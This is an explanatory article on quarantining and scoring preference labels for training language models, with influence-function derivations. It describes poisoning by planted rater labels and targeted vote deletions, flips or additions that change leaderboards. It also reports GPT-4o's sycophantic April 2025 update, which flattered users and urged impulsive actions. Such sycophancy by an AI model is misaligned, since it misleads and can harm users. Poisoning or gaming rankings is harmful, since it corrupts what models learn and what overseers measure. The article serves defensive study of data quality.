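# Label-influence analysis and the quarantine of low-trust training data

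## What is label quarantine, and what is it meant to keep out?

Label quarantine means keeping training labels out of the training set until the developer has checked them and decided whether to admit, correct, down-weight or reject them. A label is any recorded judgement used for training, such as a class, a rating or a choice between two answers. Quarantine matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers shape these models' behaviour with judgements from thousands of strangers and, increasingly, from other models, and they seldom see how any one judgement was made.

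Most of the labels at issue are preference labels. A rater, meaning anyone who gives labels, reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. The training material for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

### Where the labels come from

Many labels come from paid workers. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers pay for expertise when the questions are hard. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, for which two vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code.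 Three to five people judged each pair.

Users provide labels too, without pay. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Visitors to LMArena, a public website, vote between answers from competing models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a simpler label that rates one answer without comparing it to another. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no obligation to judge carefully.

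Models can also judge answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores determine the preference label. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes such AI judges as standard. They are cheap and do not tire, but their faults carry over into the datasets they label. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, the judge behind several older public datasets, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

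### From a label to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a language model on preference labels, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then collects preference labels on pairs of its answers. These labels are used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

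The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Training minimises this loss for each label:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected answer 1, the gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −1, σ(−1) would be about 0.27, and the loss would be about 1.31.

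How strongly a label affects the reward model's scores depends on the slope of the loss, whose size is 1 − σ(gap). The slope's size is 0.27 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.73 for the label that contradicts it. The contradicting label therefore has almost three times as much effect, whether it is a mistake or an expert's considered view.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the same labels, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It uses the same loss, but replaces the reward model's score for an answer with a constant times the logarithm of a probability ratio. The ratio is the probability that the language model being trained gives the answer, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it.

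### Four labels that look the same

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference label as a prompt, two answers and a 0 or a 1. The loss function requires only these, and they don't record why the rater chose one answer over the other.

Suppose raters compare two answers to the prompt "My brother wants to borrow money and may never pay it back. Should I lend it?" Answer A is two sentences long and advises lending no more than one can afford to lose, on written terms. Answer B is four paragraphs long. It says one should help a brother without asking for paperwork, and near the end it recommends a particular loan app to anyone short of cash. Most raters choose A. Four choose B, and their records in the dataset are identical even though the causes differ. The first rater has been working for six hours and presses the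 wrong key. The second skims both answers and picks the longer one, as she nearly always does. The third works for the company that makes the app. The fourth has read both answers closely and sincerely prefers B, since his family would consider a written contract between siblings an insult.

The wrong key is random error. Cai and Li model it with one number per user, the attentiveness η, which runs from 0 to 1. If a share p of the population prefers answer A, a user with attentiveness η chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). With p at 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time, a half-attentive one 65%, and a user with η = 0 tosses a coin. Error of this sort blurs the majority's preference without reversing it, and more labels bring the preference back into view. (A spammer, a rater who answers without doing the task, is the extreme case, though one who always clicks the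 left-hand answer is no longer random.)

Careless raters' errors may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who had scored the same or similar material more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the same person's scores for two similar prompts differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 cases. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and averaging over all raters does not remove that kind of bias. Some of the gap may be arithmetic, since a person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also gives the most severe ratings possible. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that errors in careless labels cancel out.

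The skimmer's habit is an example of systematic bias. Min and colleagues study two common forms: length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, and sycophancy bias, a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preference for fluent but wrong answers and a drift in raters' standards over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers distortions that vary with the rater's condition during the work. More labels from the same source only reinforce these biases in the reward model. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that several changes together had weakened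 the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

A rater's preference counts as a bias only if it departs from the developer's standard. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that on LMArena a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while the paid raters of HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, marked answers down for going along with violent or illegal requests. Neither group was careless, but a developer who mixes the two datasets has to decide which group's judgments to trust.

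The app maker's employee is poisoning the data, because he gives the label in order to change what the model learns. Poisoning differs from random error and bias in its intent, which can't be seen in a single record. He may label a thousand other pairs carefully and honestly, and answer dishonestly only when the app comes up. On a platform where users write their own prompts, he can also make it come up often. A poisoner who learns of a new check can adapt to it, whereas random error and bias don't change in response.

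The fourth rater's choice is a minority-view label and needs no correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one user wants detail that another finds tedious. This makes estimates of "noise" in preference data hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 38.97%, or 125,334 of 321,600 labels, but acknowledges that label noise is ambiguous where the judgement is subjective. That would be a surprisingly high rate of mistakes, so some of the labels counted as noise, perhaps many, are likely to reflect honest disagreement.

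Common cleaning rules do not make the distinction either. Wang and colleagues had raters score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is), kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. If five raters scored the two answers about the brother −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the rule would keep the first three, round their average to −2, and discard the scores of the two raters who preferred B, one of them strongly. The finished dataset shows very high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute in part to this removal of outliers and contested pairs.

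A developer needs more than the label to tell these four causes apart. A rater who made a slip will probably not repeat it when shown the same pair again. A preference for longer responses shows up across unrelated topics, while a poisoner's choices cluster around their target. A rater with a sincere view tends to express it on related questions too, and can usually give a reason for it.

### The workflow in outline

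The work starts with recording each label's source, meaning the rater, vendor, platform, public dataset or model that its batch came from. The record should also include the date, the instructions the rater saw and the models that wrote the two answers. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct any of this afterwards. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that since 2022 the developers of major models have almost stopped publishing who their raters are or how they train them.

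The developer then holds the labels outside the training set. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or nothing about which raters were inconsistent, so developers can't rely on those traits to screen out unreliable raters in advance. They have to examine the labels themselves, together with each rater's record on test questions.

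The next step is to score single labels and slices. A single label's score is often its influence, the estimated change in a trained model, or in its loss on chosen test examples, when that label gets slightly more weight. The test examples form the validation set, a small collection of labels that the developer trusts. A slice is a group of labels with something in common, such as a source, a topic or a feature of the preferred answer. The two kinds of score catch different problems. A tired rater's mistake fits no pattern, so only a score for that single label can expose it. Forty votes for the loan app, however, may each look harmless until someone examines them together.

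A high score is a reason to review labels, but it doesn't by itself show that they are bad. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters from the vendor Scale AI mostly called one answer clearly better, while raters from the vendor Translated tended to rate the two answers as nearly tied. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between one source's labels and the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters to judge more or less boldly, or that Translated's raters, who handled the questions in languages other than English, may have had easier prompts. Neither explanation would justify discarding the labels. A reviewer can read the pairs of answers and, in this dataset, the sentence or two each rater wrote to justify the choice.

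The developer then decides what to do with each label. If the label is a plain slip, the developer can reverse it. Labels from a rater who always takes the longer answer might stay in at a reduced weight. At a quarter weight, the contrary label from the numerical example pulls with a force of 0.18 instead of 0.73. The developer removes poisoned labels and treats everything else from their source as suspect, but admits sincere minority labels. Ghafouri and colleagues place a comparable sorting step before the reward model. They would exclude or down-weight answers with no opinion behind them, rework the task where the question misled people, and keep genuine preferences, using methods that represent disagreement instead of averaging it away.

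When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the harm data, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

### What "before training" means

Most influence methods can score a label only with a model that has already learned from it. Min and colleagues, for example, first trained a reward model on 15,000 labels, including some they had deliberately falsified, and then computed how each label had affected the model's loss on the validation set. Scoring labels "before training" therefore means scoring them before training the model intended for release. The quarantined labels still train the small or pilot model used for the analysis.

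In RLHF, the reward model is a natural pilot because it is trained before the reinforcement learning. A developer can train one reward model, use it to inspect the labels, clean them and train a second before the language model has learned from either. DPO has no reward model stage, so the developer has to add a trial run on a smaller language model. In both cases the analysis assumes that labels that influence the pilot would also influence the full-sized model, which the procedure does not guarantee.

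Some slice methods work from the data alone, without a reward model. Movva and colleagues use a ready-made model to turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and extract from the differences a few dozen features that people can read, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request". These features can be found before any labels are collected. Once there are labels, a simple regression shows which features are associated with being chosen. This describes the raters' choices but doesn't show whether a model trained on them would pick up the same habits.

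Each new batch of labels has to pass through quarantine before the model's next update. After reinforcement learning, a language model's answers differ from those its reward model was trained on, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by collecting new labels in rounds. Updates can also be frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year.

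## How can a few labels change what a model learns?

How much harm a bad label does depends on the other labels. Random errors largely cancel because they push the model in both directions, but labels that push it the same way add up, even if the labelers didn't coordinate.

### Random errors cancel, coordinated ones add up

Suppose raters vote for answer A or answer B, and the margin is the number of votes for A minus the number for B. A rater who votes by coin toss changes the margin by +1 or −1 with equal probability. A thousand such raters change it by zero on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √1,000, or about 32. A hundred raters who all vote for B lower the margin by 100.

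n coin-flips move the margin by about √n, while n one-sided votes move it by n. Matching the hundred votes for B would take 10,000 coin-flips, and the difference grows with the dataset. If 1% of a million labels are coin-flips, they shift the margin by about 100, but if they all favor the same side, they shift it by 10,000.

Many real errors are partly correlated. If every pair of votes has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). With 1,000 votes and a ρ of only 0.01, that is about 105, more than three times the figure for independent coin-flips. Nobody would notice such a small correlation by comparing two raters. A shared taste, such as the dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found among LMArena's voters, is enough to produce it without coordination.

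Random labels still do some damage, because they replace informative ones. If 1,000 careful raters would have split 600 to 400 in favor of answer A, replacing them with raters who flip coins reduces A's expected lead from 200 to zero.

A reward model adds up labels in much the same way. When it scores two answers equally, each label exerts a pull of 0.5 on the gap between their scores, which is the slope of the loss at that point. A hundred labels that all pull the same way add up to a net pull of 50, compared with about 16 for a thousand labels chosen by coin flip.

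### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes can decide a result if someone picks them for their effect. They used public leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena (LMArena's original name). The main dataset holds 57,477 user votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competing language model one score, fitted to its wins and losses, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The leaderboard ranks the models by score.

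Testing every possible deletion is infeasible, because there are more than 10^194 ways to remove just 57 of the votes, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues use influence to narrow the search. They fit the scores to all the votes and take two models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place. For each vote, including votes between other models, they estimate how much the gap between the two scores would change without it. They sort the votes by this estimate, delete those that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fit the scores again from scratch. The method never reports a false flip, because the refit shows whether the order has changed.

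The search can miss sets of votes whose deletion would change the leaderboard's ranking, because several votes may matter a great deal together although none looks important alone. Statisticians call this problem masking. A leaderboard may therefore be fragile even if the search finds no such set. If the search does find one, the number of votes in it is an upper limit on the number of deletions needed.

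On Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes (0.003% of the total) swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting just one changed the top ten.

In both of the decisive votes, one of the two leading models lost to a much weaker one. One user asked how to package Python classes for installation and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off partway. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7b, most of which had little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated them easy to tell apart and picked the losing answer each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the users may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better, but the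 votes don't show which of these happened.

Upsets like these have extra influence for the same reason that the contradicting label does in a reward model. If the fitted scores give the favourite a 95% chance of winning, the gradient on the score difference has a size of 0.05 for a vote for the favourite and 0.95 for a vote against it.

The search moved one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, into the top three by removing 29 votes, all of which that model had lost. Deleting votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader kept its place in all 100.

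They compared leaderboards by the number of chosen deletions that put a new model on top:

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes | Deletions | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
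| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is by far the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, mostly graduate students. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench also holds up well with a language model as judge. It also compares only six models, whereas Chatbot Arena has dozens, some with almost equal scores. The size of the gap between the top models clearly matters. When Huang and colleagues removed all the matches of Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. They found the same fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Basketball results aren't subject to mis-clicks,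 so a ranking can depend on a few records even when every record is correct.

Collecting more votes won't necessarily fix this. According to the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the work, also titled *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, the sensitivity comes from the ratio of signal to noise and does not disappear as data accumulates. Error bars don't remove it either. LMArena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place, and deleting 29 votes was enough to change the group in first place.

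These results concern rankings and don't show that two labels can change a trained language model. When two scores are nearly equal, a slight change can reverse their ranking. A reward model trained on the same votes would probably give nearly the same scores with or without two of them. Leaderboards and reward models share the Bradley-Terry loss, and the effect of one-sided labels accumulates in both. But only training a model can show how many poisoned labels it takes to change its behaviour. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might inspire more thoughtful ways of collecting them.

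### Adding and reversing votes

Someone trying to change a ranking usually can't delete other people's votes, but may be able to cast new ones. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to adding votes and flipping them (reversing the recorded winner). On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, five deletions, three flips or nine additions changed the leader.

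Flipping a label changes the simple margin between A and B by two votes, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Deleting a label changes the margin by only one, so a rater who gives a wrong answer does more harm than one who gives none. On MT-bench, 46 flips had the same effect as 92 deletions, and on Vision Arena, 25 flips had the same effect as 50 deletions.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested the effect of adding votes, varying how much control the person adding them had. In the strictest version, that person could choose only which two models were compared, and the model with the higher score always won. Nine such comparisons were still enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena. Choosing which models people compare can therefore change a ranking even if every added vote goes to the higher-scoring model. But on MT-bench, Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, additions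 equal to 5% of the dataset did not change the leader.

The two studies disagree on some counts. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, while Huang and colleagues needed two and 18. Neither search is certain to find the smallest set of votes, and the studies may have prepared the data differently. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a handful of deliberately chosen changes can do what hundreds of random ones usually can't.

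Even targeted changes leave most of a ranking unchanged. Thirty targeted flips on Chatbot Arena lowered Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical, to about 0.985. With 64 models, this means roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Thirty random changes left τ close to 1. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to overtake its neighbour by more than the uncertainty in both scores. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though on Chatbot Arena 12 flips were enough for the models in 22nd and 23rd place.

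Removing a whole group of votes had wider effects. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every match involving one well-connected model, which accounted for 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena votes. As a result, 28 models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A developer who quarantines a large share of the training data should expect changes outside the topic or source that prompted the concern. The researchers recommend responding to highly influential votes with cautious reporting, further data collection or a delayed update, and they don't treat influence as evidence that a vote is invalid.

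### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows what can happen when user feedback enters the training of a deployed model. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

Adding a new signal can change which answer scores highest, even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2.0 points and a flattering answer 1.5, while user feedback gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 1.0. If user feedback has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer wins by 2.0 to 1.9. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 2.1 to 2.0, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real weights, but the example shows how the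 update could weaken the influence of the main signal, which OpenAI says had kept sycophancy in check.

Besides adding the thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a model that flattered users and, OpenAI writes, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

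Several checks missed the problem. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tests before release, generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had just been used in training. Users' preference for agreeable answers would have raised the model's scores in both training and the test.

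Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times gives a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper as reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

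OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

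OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also changed the training for GPT-5, released that August, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong. The *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

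We don't know how much of the April failure came from the thumbs ratings, and OpenAI gave no figure in its early assessment. To isolate their effect, the company would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models, but it reports no such experiment. It also doesn't say how many ratings it used, how much weight they carried, or whether a small group of very active users supplied many of them.

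Comparing GPT-4o before and after the update wouldn't settle the matter either, because several things changed at once. The earlier version may not have been a clean baseline. In its first statement, OpenAI said it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models in general, so the ratings may have affected GPT-4o before April. The Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates one of the first warning signs to March, when company leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails suggest that some of the trouble predates the update, although they don't measure sycophancy.

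The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a few labels can do, but better evidence about the direction in which labels can push a model. OpenAI doesn't claim that the ratings were false or malicious, and a user who gives a thumbs-up to a comforting answer may mean it. A search for mistaken labels might have found very few, even if the ratings as a whole favoured agreeable answers.

### Why an error count misleads

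Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference labels, of which 500 concern borrowing money. Among these, 300 favour answers that don't mention a particular loan app and 200 favour answers that recommend it, a margin of 100 against the app. If careless raters had chosen answers at random for 5% of the dataset, 5,000 labels would be worthless, but only about 25 of those would concern borrowing. The margin against the app would fall to about 95, give or take 5.

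Suppose instead that the raters are careful, but the app maker's employees add 200 labels in favour of the app. The margin becomes 100 in its favour. A developer who counted bad labels would rate the careless dataset 25 times worse than the poisoned one, although only the poisoned one teaches the model to recommend the app. To tell the two apart, the developer has to estimate which way each label pushes the model and how many others on the same topic push it the same way.

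## How is a label's influence calculated?

The direct way to measure a label's effect is to train the model with and without it, then compare the resulting models. Doing this for 100,000 labels, at an hour per training run, would take more than eleven years. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut that statisticians developed in the 1970s. It gives one label slightly more weight, uses calculus to find how the fitted model would shift, and extrapolates from that small shift to the effect of removing the label.

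### The derivation

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all n labels as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Here z is one labelled example and L(z, θ) is its loss. For a preference label, L is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The derivation needs two kinds of derivative. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. At the best-fitting parameters, θ*, the gradient of the average loss is zero because the labels pulling each parameter up balance those pulling it down. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives, which describe how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. With a single parameter, it is the curvature of the loss. An extra pull moves the lowest point of the loss curve much less in a steep-sided valley, where the Hessian is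 large, than in a shallow one.

Now give label z a small extra weight ε. The new best fit minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), so at that point the gradient of this sum must be zero:

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

Call the shift in the parameters Δ. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about HΔ. The label's own gradient changes too, but that change is multiplied by the tiny ε and can be ignored. This leaves:

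HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Dividing the change in the parameters by ε gives the label's influence on them, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), which is minus the inverse Hessian times the loss gradient. Each label has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes it.

A developer usually cares less about the parameters than about the loss on the validation set, V. By the chain rule, the influence on V is the gradient of V multiplied by the influence on the parameters:

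influence on validation loss = −∇V(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

(The raised T means that we multiply matching entries of the two lists and add the products.) Min and colleagues apply this formula to reward models, using the Bradley-Terry loss for both the training and validation labels. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful as measured by that validation set. A negative score means the label is helpful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a different sign convention, in which a positive score marks an example that supports the model's prediction. A developer who confused the two conventions would discard the most helpful labels.

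The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, meets these conditions when it includes a penalty on large parameters, but deep neural networks generally don't.

### Fifty labels and one parameter

Suppose 50 raters each compare two answers that differ only in format: one uses a numbered list and the other uses plain text. Forty choose the list and ten choose plain text. The reward model has one parameter, θ, the number of points it adds for a list, so it predicts that a rater will pick the list with probability σ(θ). The best fit makes this probability 0.8, which gives θ = ln(40/10) ≈ 1.386.

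At that point, each agreeing label has a gradient of −0.2 and each dissenting label has a gradient of 0.8. The forty agreeing gradients sum to −8 and the ten dissenting gradients sum to 8, so they cancel. The Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

A dissenting label's influence on θ is therefore −0.8/0.16, or −5. Multiplying this by −1/50 gives the estimated effect of removing the label, +0.100. Refitting the model to the other 49 labels gives θ = ln(40/9) = 1.492, an actual change of +0.105. An agreeing label's influence is +1.25, so the estimated effect of removing it is −0.025, which matches the refit to three decimal places.

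A dissenting label therefore has four times the influence of one that agrees, whether the dissent is a mistake or a sincere opinion. As a result, a filter for influential labels will tend to select minority views along with mistakes.

Koh and Liang use the same method to estimate the effect of changing a label, taking weight away from the old version and giving it to the new one. Reversing one dissenting label should raise θ by 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125, and the refit gives 0.130. Reversing the label has only about 1.25 times the effect of deleting it, rather than twice the effect as in a plain vote count, because one more agreeing label adds little to a score that already favours lists.

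Suppose the developer scores the labels against a validation set of ten trusted comparisons, and the list wins nine of them. The gradient of the average validation loss is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. A dissenting label scores −(−0.1) × 0.8/0.16 = +0.5, and an agreeing one scores −0.125. Removing one dissenting label should lower the validation loss by 0.5/50, or 0.010, and refitting the model without that label lowers it by 0.0097.

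If the list had won only seven of the ten trusted comparisons, the validation gradient would be +0.1 and every sign would flip. The dissenting labels would score −0.5, ranking them as the most helpful in the dataset. With eight wins out of ten, every label would score zero. The scores measure labels against the opinions of the people who labelled the validation set, so a developer who chooses those people badly will get clear-cut scores that have the wrong sign.

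Koh and Liang also describe a version that needs no trusted set and measures each label's influence on its own loss. This calculation squares the label's gradient, so dissenting labels stand out even more. In the example, a dissenting label scores 16 times as high as an agreeing one.

### What the Hessian contributes

The gradient gives the direction and strength of a label's pull on θ, and the Hessian accounts for all the other labels. Suppose the 50 comparisons belong to a dataset of 10,000 labels, and the other 9,950 have nothing to do with lists. Removing one dissenting label still raises θ by about 0.1. If the dataset instead held 5,000 comparisons about lists, split in the same proportions, removing one dissenting label would raise θ by only 0.001. The label's gradient is 0.8 in both cases, but the Hessian is larger in the second because more labels constrain θ. Influence can therefore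 expose a handful of planted labels on a rare topic.

Koh and Liang demonstrate this with a logistic regression model trained on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who weren't, leaving three readmissions among four, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. They scored every training patient's influence on one of those errors and found that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The model's coefficients didn't single out the children, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

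Searching for similar examples is not a substitute for using the Hessian. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving the Hessian out made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising another 7, but the full calculation showed that many were harmful.

### Removing several labels at once

For a group of labels, the formula gives the sum of the individual scores. That sum can be badly wrong, as the dissenting labels in the example show:

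| Dissenting labels removed | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.105 |
| 5 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| 9 | +0.90 | +2.30 |
| 10 | +1.00 | grows without bound |

Each removal leaves fewer labels against lists, so each remaining one has more effect on θ. Removing the ninth raises θ by 0.69, almost seven times the estimate. Once the tenth is removed, all the labels favour lists, so a higher θ always lowers the loss and θ grows without limit. Penalising large parameters or stopping the training early would keep θ finite, but the sum of the scores would still be smaller than the total change in θ.

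Adding labels produces the opposite error, an overestimate. The scores predict that ten more dissenters would lower θ by 1.0, but refitting with 40 labels on one side and 20 on the other lowers it by only 0.69.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how serious the problem is on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples for each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. To make the test hard, they filled many of the groups with examples that were similar to each other or had a high influence on one test example. They then removed each group, retrained the model, and compared the result with the summed scores.

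The summed scores usually underestimated the true effect, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was between 0.89 and 0.99. The scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide which source to investigate first, but they don't reliably predict how much removing it would change.

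The estimate does not always give a good ordering. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which it had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation, the Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed labels. In the example with ten dissenters, the Newton step predicts a change of +1.25 for removing all ten, which is better than the estimate's +1.0 but still far from the true change. The Newton step was accurate on most of Koh and colleagues' real datasets, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group.

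Koh and colleagues also scored the crowdworkers who wrote examples for MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence agrees with or contradicts another. The rank correlation between these scores and the results of actual retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others, which a single score for each worker would have hidden. All of these tests used logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left open whether neural networks behave the same way.

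Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also warn that summed scores don't give a group's effect. They describe how Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small language model back to its training documents. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of the documents cut it by a third, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 21%. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and a few odd words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and worked with individual words and word fragments, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

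### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Min and colleagues trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a comparatively small set of added weights. That still left 42 million trainable parameters. A full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so practical methods avoid building it.

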